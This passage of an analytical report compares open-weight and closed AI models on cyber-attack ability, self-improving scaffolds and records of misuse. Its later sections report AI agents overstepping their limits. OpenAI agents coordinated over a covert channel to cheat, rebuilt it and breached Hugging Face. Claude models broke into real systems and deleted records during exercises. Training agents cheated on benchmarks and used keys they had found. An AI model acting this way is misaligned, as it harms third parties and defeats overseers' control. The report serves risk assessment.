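Changing the system can have a large effect. In Semgrep's test, narrowing the input raised Opus 4.6's result from 0 to 8 out of 8. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete. For GPT-5.3 Codex, increasing the token budget from 2 million to 10 million raised the estimate from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", although the consultancy sells cyber services and benefits from that message.

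Changing the model can matter just as much. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A better scaffold might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has shown that it could close that gap.

Fort's claim therefore seems most plausible for detecting flaws once a system has narrowed down which code to check, where an attacker can make many cheap attempts instead of using a stronger model. It seems less plausible for long attacks, where a model must keep planning and recover from its own mistakes. Fort himself suggests that frontier models stand out in building complex exploits, though he expects tools to narrow that gap.

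Open-weight models have since made progress on exploits too. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already published fixes for these flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users. The result therefore counters the objection that open models can only detect flaws, although someone else had still found these flaws first.

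### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually express the difference between open and closed models in months. They take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same tests, and subtract the release dates:

*lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model*

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the open-weight models' lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several cyber ranges. The main range was The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

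Two other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used an index that Epoch AI builds from cyber benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The Lyptus study used 291 tasks.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
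| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models generally | 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates measure slightly different things. GLM-5.2 alone lags by 4 months on short tasks and nearly 7 on ranges. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long task. If the model loses track, an attacker with a better scaffold might help it.

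The lag may also be shorter for a determined attacker. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if DeepSeek sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

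#### The test of Kimi K3

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in capability. In July 2026, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which the model must exploit a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Models receive credit for partial progress. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

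The difference was larger on the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 never did. But on The Last Ones, K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the best closed models. K3's result on the range showed that it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network, but someone who looked only at ExploitBench's top outcome would have thought it could not carry out a serious attack.

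UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the 76.2% is close to the R of a restricted model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, the common practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain K3's weakness at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of this skill. If that is right, a closed model's safeguards can also slow the spread of its abilities to open models. The explanation would also fit Epoch AI's estimate that the lag in general capability has averaged only four months since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for cyber capability.

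The explanation is still a hypothesis, and any such effect did not last long for Moonshot. K3.1 Pro, released three months after K3, did far better on the company's own exploit-writing test, even without the specialised security data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

In December 2026, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models worked in the same agent setup with standard security tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as released, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

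| Cyber range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company network with basic protections; the model starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: stronger protections; the model starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: well-secured network with no planted route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The models' partial progress was also similar. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 of 23 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. On the advanced version, Mythos 5's best attempt ended at step 21.

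Ten attempts were enough to show that K3.1 Pro can complete such an attack, but too few to show which model is better. The 95% range for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 3% to 56% for 2 in 10. If Mythos 5 were twice as reliable, succeeding 40% of the time against K3.1 Pro's 20%, it would still do no better than K3.1 Pro in about 22% of such comparisons. It is therefore fair to describe the models' results as comparable, but too strong to call them equal.

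Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost about the same, each success on Doing Life would cost around $140 (42 / 0.3), and each success on the advanced version around $420. These amounts are small compared with the wages of a skilled intruder, but both estimates are rough because they are based on few successes.

The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route in. Martin quotes AISI's warning that neither range "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". AISI did not compare the two models on writing exploits, where K3 had been weakest.

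Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, so an open model that matches Mythos 5 has probably also reached Mythos Preview's level, at least on network attacks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The restriction therefore seems to have given defenders in Project Glasswing roughly that long to find and repair flaws before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

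#### The frontier has moved on

By the time K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI's newest models were far ahead of both. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Full attacks on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
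|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A dozen attempts per model are more than enough to show a difference in capability here. If K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally capable and had 12 successes between them in 24 attempts, the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra would have all 12 is about 1 in 2.7 million.

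The true difference could still be smaller than the difference in scores. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If AISI corrected the error before testing K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, those two faced a harder range. GPT-6.2 Astra also ran with its cyber safeguards off and no security team watching.

However, other tests support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

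### How long a pre-release result stays informative

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, any safety argument that relies on restricted release holds for only about that long. Suppose the imagined developer finds that its model can take over a company network, and offers it only to approved users from 1 January. An open-weight model of similar ability should appear between the start of May and the start of August. Once it does, the original evaluation will still be accurate for the restricted model, but R − B will be about zero, so restricting the model will prevent little misuse.

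The period starts at the model's release rather than at its test. If the developer tested the model in October and released it in January, the test result would be 7 to 10 months old when the open model arrived. The date an open model's weights are published also matters. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but users could not run it on their own computers until Moonshot published the weights a few weeks later. Until then, Moonshot could have monitored or blocked users.

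GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in mid-November 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy will come out between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. That fits the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast, which Martin reports, that open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of models. In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro has since matched a model of that generation on ranges, so the estimate has held in one demanding case. But the next jump may be harder to match, or a developer may release an open model that does not lag at all.

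The same number of months can also stand for a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of task that the best models can finish doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks longer than open ones by a factor of

*2^(L/D)*

Yellow reports that AISI estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can finish doubles. The estimate was every 8 months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. If open models lag by 4 to 7 months, closed models can finish tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as open models can at the slower rate, and 1.8 to 2.8 times as long at the faster rate. Closed models' lead in ability can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant, while open models still become much more dangerous each year.

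Evidence that frontier models fail at a task also goes out of date. If testers elicit the best closed model's capabilities well and it still cannot break into a well-secured network, then probably no open model can either, and defenders might expect that to remain true for at least as long as open models lag behind closed ones. But the result doesn't show what the next closed model can do. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", but two models solved it the first time the institute tested them.

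Developers who rely on restricted release would therefore need to keep testing the open-weight models that are approaching theirs, using the scaffolds attackers are likely to use. Governments may not do this testing. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework does not appear to cover open models so far.

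## Evidence on models that improve their own performance

An attacker who can't build a good scaffold may not have to, because the model may be able to build one. Writing a scaffold is one of four main forms of self-elicitation:

- Choosing a better strategy: the model examines a failed attempt, or compares several plans, and decides what to try next.
- Writing tools or a scaffold: the model changes the code around it, for example by giving itself a better file editor.
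- Directing copies of itself: one instance divides up the work, and other instances do the parts or check them.
- Training another model: the model gathers data and retrains a second model, which may be a copy of itself.

In the notation used earlier, a novice's A then includes every method the model can find with the novice's money and time, so testing the model with a plain scaffold is a poor way to estimate what a novice could do with it.

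A small budget can hide the effect, because the model has to spend something on improving itself before it gains anything. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time with a fixed scaffold. For $200, the model can write a better scaffold that raises the success rate to 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success are:

| Total budget | Fixed scaffold | Scaffold the model builds |
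|---|---|---|
| $200 | 18% | 0% |
| $400 | 33% | 64% |
| $1,000 | 63% | 98% |

A tester with $200 would conclude that letting the model build a scaffold wastes money, while an attacker with $400 would find it worth the cost. Testers are often short of money and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers got days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that larger cyber tests were becoming prohibitively expensive.

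### Choosing a better strategy

To choose a strategy well, a model needs a reasonable estimate of what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, asked 15 models to predict whether they would succeed at Python coding tasks before attempting them. All were overconfident. They then imagined a contractor that can do half of the tasks it is offered, earning 1 for each success and losing 1 for each failure. With perfect self-knowledge, it would earn 0.5 per task offered. GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that it accepted every task and earned nothing. It earned about 0.1 per task offered when it could accept only tasks on which its confidence was at least 97%, a threshold chosen with knowledge of its record.

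More capable models were no better at judging their own abilities in eight of the nine comparisons. That limits self-elicitation, since a model that misjudges its abilities will spend its budget on plans it can't carry out. The limit matters less where the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, because failed attempts there have little consequence. The study used single-step tasks with reasoning turned off, so current agents may judge their abilities better.

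Researchers can also find out what a model can do by having it test itself. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had GPT-4o invent tasks, attempt them and score the results. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 tasks that differed enough from earlier ones to keep, at about $0.10 each. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though these were slightly generous and less reliable on the hardest tasks.

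This method maps a model's abilities but does not improve them. It could still show an attacker or a tester which abilities to build on. The map was incomplete, because about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

Deciding which experiment to run next is a harder kind of strategic choice. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested it on eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The baseline was the best attempt by a human expert on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts who worked under the same conditions. The measure was:

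*compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same score*

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123, including salaries, for the experts' runs. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, although the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. On problems like these, someone with no research training could now get better choices of experiment from a model than from a specialist.

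When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, neither drop was statistically significant, but both fit the earlier prediction that self-elicitation works best where a model can check its own success. The strongest experts repeated experiments to see whether a small improvement was luck, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did. None of 540 solutions the models submitted contained a component new to the research literature.

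### Writing tools and scaffolds

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The first version was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a simple file editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a change and makes it. The system then tests the new version and keeps it if it can still edit code. The underlying model stays the same.

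After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best.

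As a control, the team had the original agent make all the changes, so that improved versions never worked on their successors. Progress slowed early, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

The size of the gains is less informative, because the team deliberately started with a basic agent. The final agent was about as good as the best open-source one that people had built for SWE-bench, but worse than the best closed ones. The search also favoured agents that happened to do well on the tasks it used. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38%, more than seven points above its score on the full benchmark.

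The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19% for the starting scaffold. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the evolved scaffold scored 33% and the starting one 23%. An attacker might therefore skip the two-week search and use a scaffold that someone else's model has already written.

A strong model can also write a scaffold for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder models had 195 questions with answers and could test their scaffolds on them. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.49 to 0.91.

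Much of that gain came from moving the reasoning into ordinary code. One of the four question sets followed rules regular enough for a program to exploit. The 0.91 result therefore reflects the weak model together with a program fitted to the test, and the gain would probably be smaller on tasks with less regular structure. The misuse concern is that someone could use a closed model to write a scaffold for an open-weight model that refuses nothing, much as they can use a closed model's answers as training data.

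Some agents write tools while they work and need no separate search for a scaffold, including *Live-SWE-agent*, a coding agent described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *SelfOp* (2026), a paper on agents for security work, describes current automated searches for scaffolds as expensive and reliant on trial and error.

### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model (one trained on text but not to follow instructions), a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agents could search the web but had no starter code, training data or plan. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5's first training session ran out of time, so the agent used less data, trained again and fixed a software error. The base model's score on a coding test rose from 0 to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and at most about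 $30 in computing.

On average across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own trained versions of the models scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because the base models scored 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, only about five points below the agent's result.

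The agents did better on narrow goals. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correct requests to software tools). Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had trained it to be good at many things. Attackers may also want only one ability, so this result may be more relevant to misuse than the average.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November on one of the same base models, Qwen3-4B:

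| Who trained the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% |
| The model's developer | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. Opus 4.6 closed 36% in March, though that figure is an average over four base models. Kimi K3, an open model, did about as well as Opus 4.8, so an attacker might not need a closed model, which could refuse or report the work. Developers may also start training models for this skill. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for it.

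These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters and harmless benchmarks. Retraining an open-weight model with trillions of parameters needs far more hardware, which a model's advice can't replace. Some agents also broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found. When Rank and colleagues caught this in a run, they gave the run the base model's score, although an attacker could use a downloaded model if it did the job.

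### Self-elicitation on hacking tasks

Two of the studies measure self-elicitation on tasks relevant to misuse, and both use hacking exercises. None measures it in biology or chemistry.

Wei and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an old open-weight model, could improve its performance without help from people or stronger models. With one attempt at each of 36 exercises from a high school competition, the model solved 58%. With 8 hours on an H100 GPU, costing less than $36, it improved on that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of the gain came from repetition, because the improved agent could make several attempts at an exercise. But having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure worked better than repetition alone.

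The model also improved on new exercises after training on just 33 of its own successes. Longer training made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less. Having the model redesign its own workflow also helped, but inconsistently. Both methods needed a lot of compute before the attack began, so they were less attractive than rewriting prompts when compute was limited.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, made a closer comparison between a fixed scaffold and one that changes. They tested four models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on capture-the-flag challenges, simulated break-ins and known flaws in real software. The fixed agent made 16 attempts at each task. The other agent had at most 16 attempts and revised its scaffold after failures. Averaged over the four models, they solved these shares of the tasks:

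| Tasks | Fixed scaffold, 1 attempt | Fixed scaffold, 16 attempts | Self-revised scaffold, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| Simulated break-ins | 32% | 45% | 66% |
| Real flaws, no description given | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| Real flaws, description given | 19% | 31% | 38% |

The average gain over 16 fixed attempts was 13.6 points. Individual combinations of model and benchmark gained between 5 and 39 points.

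The fixed agent had almost stopped improving by its fourth attempt, and another 12 attempts added only 1.4 points on average. Wei and colleagues sensibly advise testers to keep adding attempts until the score levels off, but a tester who did so here would have stopped well short of what the model could do. When a score has leveled off, more attempts of the same kind will not help much, but the model may still be capable of more.

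The two agents had the same number of attempts, but the self-revising agent could make up to 60 extra model calls per task to rewrite its scaffold, and it needed further calls to summarise and diagnose its failures. Giving the fixed agent more attempts would probably not have closed the gap, because it gained little after its fourth.

It is less clear that CyberEvolver removes the need for skill. Researchers designed its procedure for diagnosing failures and choosing which versions to keep, and that design mattered. A different self-improvement method, ACE, did worse than 16 fixed attempts in 10 of the 16 combinations, though it appears to have had only four attempts. A novice could not easily have designed CyberEvolver, but would not need to, because its developers have released it.

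#### What carries over from coding and research

A program can often check whether a coding or hacking attempt succeeded, so the loop of trying, checking and revising should carry over from coding to hacking. But specific improvements to a coding agent may not help it hack. Fan and colleagues argue that coding tasks share tools and routines, so a better file editor helps with many of them, while each hacking target may need its own approach. In their tests, a self-improvement method built for coding agents did worse than CyberEvolver.

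The research results are most relevant to retraining open-weight models, because that is also machine-learning work. They provide little evidence about biology. If hiding the score halves a model's efficiency on computer-based tasks, slow and unclear laboratory feedback could reduce it even more.

Neither hacking study tested a leading closed model, so the effect on frontier models is uncertain. Such a model might gain less because its training has already made it good at long tasks, or gain more because it writes better scaffolds. Qian and colleagues found evidence for both effects. Weaker target models gained more from a scaffold, and builder models that reasoned more wrote better scaffolds. In the CyberEvolver tests, Kimi K2.5 had the highest starting scores and gained 13 points on average, while the other three models gained between 10 and 18.

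### Cooperating agents and the 2026 test incidents

None of these experiments isolates what a model gains by directing copies of itself. Multi-agent systems that people have built offer a rough guide. In Fan and colleagues' tests, these systems beat single agents designed by people in 13 of 16 combinations and lost in the other three. The settings differed, so the extra agents may not explain the results.

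Agents at OpenAI cooperated on their own in 2026. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. Nobody had told them to carry out a cyber operation. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents recreated their communication channel. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the agents worked together to break into infrastructure supporting the company's cyber tests.

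The agents later used the channel in the July attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The episode shows that agents can coordinate without a person directing them. Nobody ran the same agents without the channel, so we cannot tell how much coordination contributed to the attack.

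Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that capability evaluations had not missed what the models involved could do. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and it required at least three previously unknown security flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could already consistently take full control of AISI's simulated corporate network, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found new flaws in widely used software in Irregular's tests. Together with other benchmarks and expert assessments, these results had led Epoch to expect that frontier models without safeguards could carry out such an attack.

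Epoch AI published this explanation the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so it is post hoc, though the evidence it cites is older. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in every attempt on Zero Energy, AISI's well-secured network, fits the explanation less well. Hugging Face may have been easier to break into, the unreleased model may have been much stronger, or cooperation may have helped. Even so, tests with human-built scaffolds revealed roughly this level of ability, so the incident is poor evidence that self-elicitation creates a large gap between tested and actual ability.

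The tests gave less warning of what the models would do with their abilities. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without cyber safeguards, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

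Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and it got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems.

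Anthropic says its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The lower rate matters for accidents but much less for misuse, because a malicious user would ask for the attack.

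In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, models went beyond the task that testers expected without anyone misusing them. The incidents are weak evidence of self-elicitation. Anthropic's cases involved single instances that did not try to coordinate, and nobody compared them with a more constrained agent. They do show that a model can work around obstacles for many hours without human guidance. A score that counts only captured flags leaves this out, so testers would have to read the logs to see it.

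### How to measure the gap

An experiment on this gap would use the same model, tasks and total budget B under two conditions:

*gap at budget B = score with the scaffold the model builds − score with a fixed scaffold*

With the fixed scaffold, the model would spend the whole budget on attempts. In the other condition, it would divide the budget between building a scaffold and making attempts, and every call would count toward the budget, including those spent on failed versions. CyberEvolver comes close to this design, but it equalised the number of attempts rather than the cost. The experiment should also cover several budgets, because the fixed scaffold may perform better at $200 but worse at $400.

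The model would need to build its scaffold on practice tasks and then be tested on new ones. Otherwise its score could be inflated, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's was on the Polyglot tasks used in its search. The new tasks should include some that the model can restart and some where a failed attempt has lasting consequences, since self-improvement may help much less with the second kind.

The instructions given to the agent also affect the results. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) recommends reporting results at several levels of help, from an open instruction, which tests whether the agent can discover a method, to a scripted procedure, which tests whether it can carry one out. To represent a novice, testers should simply ask the model to improve its performance. PostTrainBench came closest to this because its agents received no plan.

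A third condition, with a scaffold built by experts, would show whether the attacker's skill still matters. If the model's own scaffold did as well as the experts', developers would have little reason to assume that unskilled attackers get less out of the model than skilled ones. If the model's scaffold beat the fixed one but fell far short of the experts', separate estimates for novices and specialists would still make sense.

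## Records of misuse from deployed models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask it to do. Several developers publish reports on the people they have banned, and these are the most direct public evidence of misuse. In each case, either capability evaluations had missed the model's ability to do what was asked, or the developer knew about the ability and its safeguards failed to keep people from using it.

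### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts in that period, but the paper covers only those with enough detail to classify the activity under MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' tactics and techniques.

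The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the person seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues wanted the score to flag someone who had built working malware with Claude even if investigators had found no victim yet. A high score means a case deserves attention, but it does not predict a successful attack.

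In the first six months, about 33% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56% did. The team takes this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily, but concedes that better detection may explain part of the rise. It is possible to work out how much better detection would have had to become to explain all of it. If the true mix of attackers had stayed the same, the odds that a banned account was medium risk or higher would have changed only because Anthropic caught and documented the two groups differently:

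*(0.561 / 0.439) ÷ (0.335 / 0.665) ≈ 2.5*

For better detection alone to explain the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That is a lot for one year, so some of the rise is probably real.

The rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher may still be less dramatic than it looks. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. The average risk score was 46.8, and between a third and just over half of all accounts were medium risk or higher. The threshold for medium risk is therefore probably near the middle of the scale, where many accounts have similar scores and a small increase would move many of them from low to medium.

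Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, and this technique was the strongest sign of high risk, partly because the scoring counts potential impact, which is greater for someone inside a victim's network than for someone still writing code. Developing malware, the most common misuse, required little more than good programming, an ability that AI developers advertise.

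Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Because skill counts towards the total, the team removed it and compared it with what remained. The correlation was r = 0.28, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the other components (r² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques was a similarly poor guide, at r = 0.27. If skill matters this little, testers should be slow to assume that an unskilled attacker will get little out of a model.

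The link between skill and risk may be stronger among attackers in general than in this sample. An account could attract Anthropic's attention because its owner was skilled or because the activity was alarming, so unskilled people doing unremarkable things were less likely to be included. Leaving them out hides some of the correlation. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding a ban.

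### The scaffold and the November 2025 campaign

Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous attackers stand out by the scaffold they build around the model. Their main evidence is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, with high confidence, to a group working for the Chinese state. The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, succeeding in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it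 had extracted.

In the study of banned accounts, this group received the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffold, which let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack and choose each next step itself.

One campaign is weak evidence for a general rule. ATT&CK has no category for a model that runs an attack by itself, so the team could not check whether scaffolds were associated with higher scores across the 832 accounts. The group also had state backing and chose valuable targets, both of which would raise its score whatever tools it used.

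In its September 2026 report, Anthropic treats autonomy and severity separately because a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. A scaffold lets an attacker do more in less time, but the damage still depends on whom they attack and what they take.

### Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to fraud. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. The main cyber cases were these:

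| Who | Recorded outcome | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations; took over 300,000 national identity records from one government authority | Chose each target |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Took more than a terabyte from a technology provider; reached the data of about 200 customers of a software company | Set goals; in the software case, AI agents did nearly all the work |
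| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; found several previously unknown flaws in a security product | Developed the tools and took part in some break-ins |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Took about 26 gigabytes from one victim; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Set the scope, then supervised little |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Set targets and managed the agents |

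Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The hacktivist is the best example, because one person did what would once have taken a team. The Chinese-speaking group is a weaker example, because its two students were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

The espionage group of 2025 had built its own framework. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, and several of them used frameworks that anyone can download. The experiments with evolved scaffolds gave reason to expect this, so a threat model in which novices have only a chat window is out of date.

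#### Stolen access

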